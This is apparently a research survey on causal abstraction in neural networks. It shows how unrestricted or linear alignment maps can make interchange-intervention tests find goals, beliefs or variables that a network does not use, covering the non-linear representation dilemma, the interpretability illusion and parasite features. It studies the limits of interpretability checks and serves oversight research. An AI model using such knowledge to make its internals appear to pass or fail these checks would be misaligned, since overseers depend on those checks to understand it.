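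He also argues that distinct regions are not enough. By Putnam's argument, an observer can assign any sequence of states to each of several touching regions of any ordinary object, such as three blocks in a wall. If whatever crosses the borders counts as the blocks' inputs and outputs, the wall as a whole goes through the transitions of any combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak adds that the construction is not hard to extend to transitions that did not actually occur.

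Much of the argument depends on that extension. Suppose the first block stands for the goal and the third for the plan. If the first block had been in a state labelled "pear", the third would have had to end up in a state with a different label. This is impossible if the third block's state doesn't depend on the first. If the third block instead records every difference in the first, an observer can choose labels to fit, but the block then does the job of a register in the copying machine. Sprevak's objection therefore depends on how much a region of fixed size can record.

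Other critics reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite automata of this kind have trivial implementations much like Putnam's if they take no input. That restriction matters here because trained networks take input. Brown also objects that these automata can perform any computation in a single step. For the fruit-seeking agent, "compute the best plan" would therefore count as one transition, regardless of how the network computes it. Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argues that no account based on matching physical states to computational states can overcome Putnam's theorem. He proposes starting instead from the functions that physical theories attribute to a system.

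Sprevak's other two challenges are less about triviality. He finds the mapping between physical and mathematical states obscure, and he denies that a list of components can capture every kind of computer. A Turing machine, for example, has a tape that holds data and a head that acts on it, but Chalmers's format puts both in one list. The fruit-seeking agent raises the same difficulty, because its goal and belief resemble data while its planner resembles the head. A list can include the plan p, but the planner is the rule that produces p, and it is less clear what it would mean for a rule to occupy a region.

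Geiger and colleagues defend a minimal notion of implementation and cite *The Varieties of Computation* (2012), Chalmers's reply to his commentators. They hold that a system can implement a computation that does little to explain its behaviour, and that a good explanation must also help predict what the system will do in new situations.

A minimal notion allows several readings of one system. Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to stop everything from implementing everything still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers had accepted this in 1996, since a computer can run two programs at the same time, and he even allowed that one physical system might support two minds. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to find and edit *the* goal of a network, because two readings could both satisfy the region condition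 but assign the network different goals.

### Does the growth defence protect networks?

Chalmers defended against the copying machine by arguing that it would grow without limit. None of these philosophers address whether this defence helps with neural networks, and the answer here is an inference from work on language models.

A layer can retain the whole input without being any wider than the one before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that standard transformers almost surely give different activations for different input texts (prompts), both when randomly initialised and after any finite number of standard training steps. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the resulting activations is a smooth function of the network's weights, of a type that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly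 small set. It is therefore enough to show that at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations, and such a choice always exists. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two prompts that gave the same activations, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) points to why such retention is possible. For a fixed vocabulary and length, there are finitely many prompts, while activations vary continuously. A single real number can distinguish any finite number of cases, so Chalmers's assumption about size does not hold for ideal networks. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns a whole activation vector, but similar reasoning seems to apply to a single unit. If so, nearly every unit in an ideal network encodes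 the entire input, and the regions do not have to grow.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes in discussing these results that actual networks store numbers with limited precision. This restores part of the defence. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the vector for one word has 768 units and, at 32 bits each, can hold at most 24,576 bits. The longest prompt the model accepts is 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which takes about 16,000 bits to specify. The vector can hold one full copy of such a prompt but not three, so a goal, a belief and a plan could not each have a region that retained the whole prompt.

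However, researchers test far fewer inputs than this. Distinguishing a million prompts takes only 20 bits, which is less than one 32-bit unit can hold. So on a realistic set of tests, every region could identify the input despite its limited size.

The network's output offers better protection, because an observer can relabel internal states freely but can't relabel a move to the right as a move to the left. Suppose the fruit-seeking agent has two units that both hold k, and the next layer reads only the first, computing p = |h₁| − 2. An observer can read the goal from the first unit and the belief from the second, so each component appears to have its own unit. But swapping the first unit copies the source's belief along with its goal, and swapping the second doesn't affect the move. Each kind of swap gives the predicted move in 8 of the 16 cases.

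This protection relies on the observer swapping the units as they are. An alignment map free to re-code the layer in any way can turn each swapped state into one that produces the predicted move. Sutter and colleagues' theorem assumes, among other things, that every layer retains its input.

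## Separate coordinates after an unrestricted re-coding rule out almost nothing

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al.) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Requiring the goal and the belief not to overlap does not avoid this result, because the paper's definition of a match already requires separate parts. This requirement rules out trivial maps only if something else first fixes or limits the coordinates in which the parts must be separate. The theorem concerns algorithms in general, so applying it to goals, beliefs and planners is an inference.

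### A definition that already demands disjointness

The definition describes what Sutter and colleagues call a distributed abstraction map. It is constructive abstraction with re-coded coordinates instead of units, so each variable of the algorithm must still have its own group of coordinates, with no overlap between groups.

The observer may not re-code the input or the output, and the network's answer is the one it ranks highest. A swap may only set a coordinate to a value that the coordinate has for some input, possibly after other swaps.

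The theorem states that every algorithm fits every network in this way if five assumptions hold:

- *Countable inputs.* One could list all possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- *No lost inputs.* Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- *Reachable outputs.* For every layer and every possible output, some activation of that layer makes the network give that output, even if no input ever produces that activation.
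- *Enough room.* The network has enough layers and units to give each variable its own unit in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- *Correct answers.* The network already gives the algorithm's output on every input.

Because of the last assumption, "every algorithm" means every algorithm that behaves like the network when nobody intervenes. An observer therefore can't use the theorem to describe a chess program as a translator. But the question about goals is usually whether a network that behaves like an agent also works like one inside, and the theorem still lets an observer answer yes.

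### How the proof builds the map

The proof covers the network one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, a layer has only countably many possible activations before anything in it is swapped, whereas a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The observer can therefore choose new coordinates that each have a different value for every activation. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so any one coordinate identifies the input and hence the value of every variable in the algorithm. The observer assigns one coordinate to the goal and another to the belief, and reads both from a list of labels.

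Suppose someone swaps the goal coordinate, so that the layer holds the source's value there and the base's values everywhere else. The network hardly ever produces such a mixture by itself, so the observer can choose which activation the inverse map assigns to it. The goal coordinate identifies the source's goal and the spare coordinate contains everything about the base, which together determine the algorithm's output. The observer picks an unused activation that makes the rest of the network produce that output. At least one suitable activation exists by assumption. When one output clearly wins, small changes to the activation don't change which one, so a whole region around that activation is suitable too. The region has room for a different activation for each mixture, which keeps the map one-to-one.

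The finished map satisfies disjointness because every variable has its own coordinate. It also satisfies locality and causal isolation in the new coordinates, since each variable needs only one of them and swapping one leaves the others unchanged. Each coordinate resembles a register in Chalmers's copying machine, which holds a record of everything. The reverse map works like an answer sheet. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than philosophers' earlier ones about rocks and walls.

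### A lookup table that passes as an agent

For the single number k = 2g + w, one smooth formula can replace the step-by-step map that separates the goal from the belief. Call the new coordinates a and b, and let

b = h₂ + (h₁³ − 7h₁)/6 and a = (h₁ − b)/2.

This sends the four states (3, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, 0) to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a now encodes only the goal and b only the belief. The map is smooth and reversible, with inverse h₁ = 2a + b and h₂ = b − (h₁³ − 7h₁)/6. Replacing a in the base state (3, 0) with its value from the source state (−1, 0) gives (−1, 1). The inverse map turns this into (−1, 0), and the agent goes right as predicted.

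Here the map arguably recovers something real, because the network computed k from a goal and a belief. The next device has neither and uses a lookup table instead. It receives an instruction to fetch one of the fruits and a view of where they are, classifies the two together as one of four scenes, and stores that scene's serial number in its first unit. The next layer finds the nearest number in the table and outputs the move listed for it.

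| Instruction | The apple is on the | Stored number | Move on the list | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | left | 2 | left | (1, 1) |
| apple | right | 9 | right | (1, −1) |
| pear | left | 4 | right | (−1, 1) |
| pear | right | 7 | left | (−1, −1) |

The serial numbers are arbitrary, but three reversible steps produce the new coordinates:

1. Look up the number in the first unit and add 3g + w to the second unit, which then holds 4, 2, −2 or −4.
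2. Use the second unit to identify the scene, subtract its serial number from the first unit and add g.
3. Subtract three times the first unit from the second, which leaves w.

Each step changes one unit by an amount that depends only on the other, so an observer can always undo it. Under this map, every goal swap turns one serial number into another, and the move listed for the new number is the predicted one. The lookup table scores 16 out of 16, the same as an agent that stores its goal and belief in separate units.

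The table passes even if an entry is missing. Suppose nobody showed the device the scene numbered 7, so its list has only 2, 9 and 4. Taking the goal from scene 4 and the belief from scene 9 gives (−1, −1), which matches no stored scene. If the observer uses 2.1 in place of 7 in the three steps, the map sends this mixture to the activation (2.1, 0). The nearest number on the list is 2, so the device moves left, just as an agent would if it wanted the pear and believed it was on the left.

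The unrestricted version still rejects the device that registers where the apple is but always moves left. Some goal swaps require a move to the right, and no activation produces one, so the device violates the assumption of reachable outputs. But the device passes if we make a trivial change, so that it would move right if its idle second unit exceeded 100, which never happens. The observer can then assign activations above 100 to the swaps that require a move to the right. The device now passes every swap when read as an agent that wants whichever fruit is on the left, which is the reading the disjointness requirement was supposed to prevent.

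### Experiments with three kinds of map

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and a greedy search assigns them to variables one at a time. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix that can rotate or reflect the layer. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network whose layers apply steps much like those in the lookup-table example.

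The researchers first used small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, trained on the equality task with two pairs of objects. Each object was a vector of four numbers. The networks were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers tried three algorithms. One stores whether each pair is equal, another stores this for the left pair only, and the last copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and measured its IIA on 10,000 new ones.

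The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the two equality algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer stored those variables separately by that layer. With non-linear maps, this drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so a researcher using them would have learned nothing about where the network keeps its variables.

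The most complex maps also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because it assumes that the network answers correctly. But in a swap, the output comes from an activation that the reverse map produces, so the map could supply answers that the network could not work out. Sutter and colleagues observe that even linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, and take this as a sign that the map may be learning the task.

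In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to use a known algorithm. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each record whether two objects are equal. The same function can be written as "B and (A or C)", so one algorithm stores "A and B" and "B and C", while the other stores "B" and "A or C". The researchers trained one network to keep the first algorithm's two variables in designated units of its second layer. With identity and linear maps, that algorithm scored perfectly there and the other scored about 0.75. When they trained in the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 0.65. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks, so the researchers could not tell from these scores which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

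Sutter and colleagues found similar results in language models. They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The maps did somewhat worse on the two smallest models after training, perhaps because those models' activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

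The maps took some effort to find. IIA could stay low for thousands of training steps before rising suddenly, and for the two smallest models the search needed 64-bit numbers to converge. The researchers repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of the largest model and could not align one that had learned the task. They attribute this to poor training of the map. Still, the maps ran on ordinary computers with limited precision, so the triviality does not arise only with infinitely precise real numbers.

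### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

The algorithm that copies the first object never did much better than chance, whichever map the researchers used. This seems to contradict the theorem, so they looked for an assumption that had failed.

Lost information does not appear to explain the map's failure. A network that only needs to know whether two objects are equal could discard the objects themselves, but 1,280,000 random inputs produced no two identical activations, and repeating the check with ten random seeds gave the same result. The map lacked the capacity to memorise the full training set. Its fit to its own training data exceeded 0.99 with 1,000 examples but got no higher than 0.55 with all 1,280,000.

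The distances between activations suggest why the list was so hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest pairs of activations that agreed on both equality variables were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pairs that disagreed were about 0.015 apart. The network had placed inputs close together when they differed only in ways it doesn't need, so a map has to magnify these tiny differences to recover the first object.

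This gives some hope of telling real variables from invented ones, because a variable that the network uses may be easier to extract than one that survives only as a trace. However, the evidence comes from one small network, and the results on random networks show that some invented variables are also easy to extract.

### What the identity map's low scores imply

The identity map permits no re-coding, so it tests the strictest version of the requirement, that the variables occupy separate units. A low score could mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm, that it spreads the variables over shared units, or that the greedy search missed a good assignment. The search scored perfectly on networks that the researchers had trained to use designated units, so it does work when a good assignment exists. For the equality task, spreading is the more likely explanation, because just rotating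 the early layers reveals variables that no assignment of units reveals.

Requiring separate units therefore blocks the trivial map, which can no longer store its list of answers, but it also rejects trained networks that seem to use the algorithm. If the same holds for goals, a high unit-level score would be good evidence that a network has a separate goal, but a low score would be weak evidence that it has no goal at all.

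Zaghw and colleagues prove that, once the coordinates have been fixed and sorted into blocks, a re-coding preserves every abstraction built on those blocks only if it re-codes each block separately and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. For example, after the exclusive-or re-coding of (g, w) as (g × w, w), setting the goal to "apple" means copying the second coordinate, the belief, into the first, so the edit no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value.

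Some abstractions survive mixing. For example, four yes-or-no variables can be split into two blocks of two, with each concept recording whether the two values in its block differ. Flipping both values in the first block whenever the third variable is "yes" mixes the blocks but doesn't change whether those two values differ. The theorem also doesn't identify the right blocks to start from. An observer who can choose the coordinates first and the blocks afterwards can still use the trivial map.

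### Whether the map works on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting. Constructing it requires perfect knowledge of the network and every activation the network can produce. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

Yet the maps in the main experiments did work on new inputs. For the language models, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When the training and test names were entirely different, the non-linear map no longer aligned the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

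This is the best evidence that an observer can use flexible maps without finding every variable in every network. But the separate coordinates don't explain the result, since the variable had its own group of coordinates in both models and both tests. The results differed because of what the researchers held out when fitting the map. Someone claiming to have found a goal would need similarly demanding tests, using fruits, rooms or instructions, for example, that played no part in the fitting. The lookup table for apples and pears would fail on a plum because it has no entry for one.

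### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. Under their minimal notion of implementation, they are inclined to count a network as implementing an algorithm even if the re-coding has no limits, because the re-coding gives an experimenter control in principle. For every question about what would happen if a variable had a different value, some operation on the network produces the answer, and changing one variable leaves the others unchanged. They compare the theorem to results showing that any system that performs a task well enough must contain a model of its surroundings. Those results also guarantee that a structure exists without restricting how it is mapped onto the system.

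They admit that this conflicts with intuition, and give a circuit for the equality task as an example. The circuit computes the final answer in one step and separately records whether the first pair is equal. It doesn't record whether the second pair is equal, but an observer can work this out by comparing the two stored values. After that re-coding, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results.

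A similar trick works on the fruit-seeking agent. Suppose a network gets its move p from a lookup table, stores it in one unit, and stores the apple's location w in another unit that nothing later uses. An observer can define the goal as p × w, the goal that would make the move sensible given the apple's location. Swapping either this "goal" or the "belief" w gives the right move in all 16 cases, because the reverse map recalculates p each time. But overwriting the second unit directly doesn't change the move, so the "belief" affects the move only through the observer's map.

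Geiger and colleagues think such cases lack explanatory value. The re-coding would probably be enough to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network at one time. But people usually want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to predict the rest, including what it will do after further training, and they often can't say exactly where a task begins and ends. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, they should also be able to handle a pair of arrows. If they can't, the original test didn't measure the ability people thought it did.

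On this view, a good map uses states that are native to how the system works, because then new inputs are likely to end up in the right places. That is plausible, but it requires deciding which states are native, and they give no general test for that. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and networks and between tasks. They also find it reassuring that the trivial maps were hard to find, and say that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copied the first object, but the same kind of map learned the other algorithms almost perfectly, even in some networks that had not been trained.

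If any re-coding is allowed, saying that a network has a separate goal rules out almost nothing. A claim that the goal located by a particular map predicts what the network does in new situations can turn out to be false.

### Limiting or scoring the map

One could also accept a more complex map only if its accuracy justifies the added complexity. Sutter and colleagues show this trade-off in the 410-million-parameter model, which began to master the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own performance. The simplest map that works is therefore more informative than the best score any map can reach.

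Nobody has found a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it there. They proposed testing how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors, but none of these settled the matter. Sutter and colleagues feel that the linear map's close match with performance favours linear codes, but concede that they can't justify this formally. Even a simple map may compute a goal instead of finding it, since computing one from the stored move and the apple's location takes a single multiplication.

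Work from 2026 mostly restricts the map in advance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) doesn't learn a map. It simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms, then compares the original and simplified networks on the activations it keeps, without re-coding them. With no learned map, there can be no list of answers hidden in one, but the same rule applied to goals would exclude an agent with rotated units. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows linear maps but limits their norm to 1, so they can't lengthen any vector or magnify a faint trace of the input into something that looks like a variable.

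*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three safeguards against maps made complex enough to pass: sorting the low-level variables into disjoint groups, testing whether a map ignores real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It concludes that they reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The theorem shows why the first and third can't suffice if the observer may re-code freely, since its trivial map uses disjoint groups and passes tests that intervene on any combination of variables.

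Linear maps can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that, when repeating a sequence, store each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. They know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, so for now restricting maps to linear ones may exclude few real variables in those models. It is less clear whether the restriction excludes enough spurious variables, because in *Parasite Features* Sutter and colleagues found some using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

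## Separate linear subspaces: what they block and what still gets through

Most interpretability researchers re-code a layer only by rotating its axes or applying another invertible linear map, and then look for each variable in its own subspace. Such a map can find variables spread over many units, but it cannot store the list of answers that the trivial non-linear maps depend on. None of the experiments below tested goals or beliefs, so applying their results to goals or beliefs is an inference.

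### How distributed alignment search works

In distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues use an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects a layer's activations without changing any lengths or angles. To find the fruit-seeking agent's goal and belief, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates the goal and the belief each get.
2. Start with a random R and multiply the layer's activations by it. The first block of new coordinates stands for the goal, the second for the belief, and the rest are left over.
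3. Run the network on a base input and two source inputs. Build a mixed vector with the goal block from one source, the belief block from the other and the leftover block from the base.
4. Undo the rotation, let the network finish its run from the mixed vector, and compare its move with the one the causal model predicts.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted move more likely, and repeat with new inputs.

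The blocks share no coordinates and R preserves angles, so the resulting subspaces are always perpendicular. If a researcher searches for the goal and the belief together, the disjointness requirement adds nothing, because the method can't return overlapping subspaces. The requirement can only matter if the researcher searches for each separately.

The training also scores a rotation only by the network's output, so one that produces the right move through a pathway the network never uses scores just as well as one that finds the real variable.

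### A network that fails the unit test and passes the rotation test

The equality network is a small example of a network that passes the looser rule but fails the strict one. It scored 1.00 with a learned rotation but only 0.73 with whole units. The 0.73 came from the assignment of units closest to the learned rotation. A brute-force search over blocks of neighbouring units reached only 0.60, so it missed at least one better assignment, and some untried set of units might score above 0.73.

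The rotation's perfect score is the best of three runs on the training data and comes from the first hidden layer. The same method scored only 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

Geiger and colleagues also checked whether a subspace that seems to hold "the first pair is equal" instead holds the two objects, which later layers then compare. They trained a second rotation inside the first to look for the first object's identity. It scored 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the relation itself.

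The result was different for BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "a man in a car" follows from "a man in a taxi". One set of 256 rotated coordinates appeared to hold whether the first word entails the second, and another 256 held whether the sentence contained a negation, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00. But a second rotation split the entailment subspace into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98. Similarly, a subspace that appears to represent a goal might hold only the information later layers use to compute the goal, and keeping it separate from the belief subspace wouldn't reveal this.

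A control experiment applied the method to untrained networks that performed at chance. The method could not raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A wide layer contains many accidental directions, and gradient descent can find useful ones.

### Which codings a rotation recovers

A rotation recovers two of the fruit-seeking agent's three original codings, the separate units and the rotated units, but not the single number. The table gives the best score a goal swap can reach when the goal gets one coordinate. It also includes the oblique coding and the lookup table of serial numbers 2, 9, 4 and 7, which has no goal.

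| Network | Best rotation | Best invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Rotated units | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Oblique | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Single number | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Lookup table | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The oblique coding uses different directions to read and store the goal, but a rotation has to use the same line for both and loses two points as a result.

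The lookup table's score is more worrying. Restricting the observer to linear maps prevents the table from getting the perfect score it reached with a non-linear map, but it still scores as well as the oblique coding and better than the single number, both of which, unlike the table, store a goal. With the axes turned by about 39°, a swap moves the stored number six-tenths of the way from the base's number to the source's. A swap from 2 towards 9 gives 6.2, the nearest entry is 7, and the move listed there happens to be the predicted one. Other serial numbers would give other scores. An imperfect score therefore can't show whether a network stores a goal awkwardly or has none.

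### The interpretability illusion

A perfect score can mislead too, even with a pure rotation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units that outputs its input unchanged. The first and third units copy the input, while the second stays at 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third carries the input to the output. The first unit is *disconnected*, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is *dormant*, because it could change the output but never varies.

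If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives the correct output, 5. Suppose we instead swap along the line halfway between the first two axes. The states differ by 4 in the first unit, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is also correct, even though the swap didn't change the third unit, which carries the signal.

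Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. They searched in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to play little part in this task. The layer, which processes each word position separately, has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

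They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the swap removed the preference on average. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a direction in the residual stream where they had independent evidence that the model stores the order of the names.

| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
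| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, the effect mostly disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps work about equally well.

The MLP direction also worked on names, objects and sentence templates not used in training. Testing on new inputs therefore didn't expose it, although such testing had exposed the non-linear maps on untrained language models. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream will contain such a direction. This requires only a disconnected direction that correlates with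 the variable and another that can influence the output.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will usually also have a disconnected part. To show this, they applied the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, this direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the reduced direction moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit's direction.

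That figure depends on whether the remaining direction is stretched back to length 1. With stretching, which Makelov and colleagues' code does according to the reply, the swap gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the loss worse, but it does the opposite. But the spurious direction, without its disconnected part, lies along the same line, so it also gives 5. Without stretching, the spurious direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one 20%. The removal test therefore can't tell the two apart in the toy network, where the output depends on a single direction. The figures from GPT-2, whose MLP block outputs 768 numbers, are better evidence for the test.

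Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They count this as a failure to find anything, whereas their own work often reaches much higher figures, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the model's preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles whether a high score would be trustworthy, given that the lookup table scores 14 out of 16 (88%).

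Part of the disagreement is about which coordinates are natural. Makelov and colleagues admit that, in the toy network, one can rotate the axes so that the spurious direction plays the role of the third unit. They call such a direction spurious in a real model because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs, so an explanation shouldn't mix their activations freely. This assumption comes from experience with such models rather than from causal abstraction.

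### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues extend the problem to directions the network does use. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. A *steering direction* controls some output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. If an alignment map links two such directions that are causally unrelated in the network, the result is a parasite feature.

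Their thought experiment starts with an ordinary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a map can combine the new unit with the direction that controls verb number, so that swapping "gender" turns "is" into "are".

Their theorem gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can do this. Let d be a state's position along the discriminative direction and s its position along the steering direction.

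- *Steerability.* Above some threshold S the network gives one output, and below −S it gives the other.
- *Discrimination.* For some threshold D, every state with the property has d above D, and every state without it has d below −D.
- *Sufficient separation.* The two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread is greater than (max + S)/2D. Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, "spread" is the largest difference in d between two states that agree on the property, and "max" is the largest size of s.

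For example, let D = 1, S = 1, max = 2, gap = 0.5 and spread = 0.2. The ratio on the left is 2.5 and the ratio on the right is 1.5, so the condition holds. The observer picks a factor between the two, say 2, and builds a map that takes the difference in d between source and base, doubles it and adds it to s. If the inputs agree on the property, s moves by at most 0.4, too little to cross a threshold. If they disagree, s moves by more than 4, enough to carry any state past the opposite threshold. Every swap therefore gives the predicted output, provided the network's normal behaviour already fits the algorithm.

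The discriminative direction and the steering direction can be perpendicular. A swap under a linear map measures the difference between source and base along a vector r and adds that multiple of a vector w. The map is invertible as long as r · w = 1. If r is the discriminative direction and w is r plus any multiple of a perpendicular steering direction, r · w is always 1, so the observer can amplify the steering as much as needed.

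Rotations are more restricted because they force r and w to be the same vector, so they can't amplify anything. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. D must exceed max + S, which is 3 in the example rather than 1, and the states that agree on the property must lie close together along both directions.

### Subject gender, verb number and carrying the one

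Each map in the experiments rotated the whole layer, then applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, then swapped the first of those two.

The first experiment tried to make a subject's gender control the number of the verb, so that "the man next to the counter" would take "is" and "the woman next to the counter" would take "are". No competent model of English works this way. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for Pythia-1B on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. Swaps using these maps strongly changed the verb's number in many layers, more than swaps using plain rotations did.

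In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did just as well. The best one scored 2.53 on a log-odds scale, meaning it made the target verb form about twelve times more likely relative to the other form. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether these rotations had found parasites. But nobody would expect this model to derive verb number from gender, so it is doubtful that a rotation alone is enough protection.

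The second experiment tested a plausible variable. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether the last digits produce a carry. If it does, replacing that value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

Three further results suggest that it was a parasite. First, Sutter and colleagues moved test inputs to points all over the learned plane and recorded how the answers changed. One diagonal separated inputs with a carry from inputs without one, while the answer depended on position along the other diagonal. In the same test on real subject–verb agreement, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own output.

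Second, they trained nine maps to make the carry change the answer by a different amount, from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Each map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Since maps can be trained to produce changes that make no sense in addition, such as 7, a map that produces a change of 10 is weak evidence that the model carries.

The third test was ablation, which removes part of an activation to see whether the network needs it. Removing the learned plane lowered Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes from the same layer in ten trials left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The learned plane matters slightly more than a random one, but the model can add without it. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof. They also note that the model may still have a carry variable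 in some non-linear form. They couldn't run an ablation for gender and verb number because the model doesn't perform that task.

### A parasite goal that is perpendicular to the belief

The same construction can produce a false goal in the apple-and-pear setting. This example is not from any of the papers. Take a device that gets its move p from a lookup table in an earlier layer, so that it behaves exactly like the fruit-seeking agent. The layer under study has four units:

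- a *note* unit that records the instructed fruit, g, and has no outgoing connections
- a *reversing* unit r, which is 0 on every normal run
- a unit that records where the apple is, w
- a unit that holds the finished move, p

The next layer computes the move as p × (1 − 2|r|), so it would reverse the move if r were 1 or −1.

We can define the "goal" as the line halfway between the axes of the note unit and the reversing unit, which a rotation can turn into a single coordinate. An agent told to fetch the apple, which it sees on the left, has the state (1, 0, 1, 1). Swapping in the goal of an agent told to fetch the pear subtracts 1 from each of the first two units and gives (0, −1, 1, 1). The move becomes 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, so the agent goes right, as the causal model predicts. If the two instructions agree, the swap changes nothing, and the false goal scores 16 out of 16 overall.

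Requiring the goal's subspace to be disjoint from the belief's would not catch the false goal, which lies along the first two units and is perpendicular to the unit that records w. If the observer also wants a belief that affects the move, a second reversing unit paired with w provides one in the same way and is perpendicular to everything else. The rule only stops the false goal from using the belief's directions, and a layer with thousands of dimensions has plenty of others.

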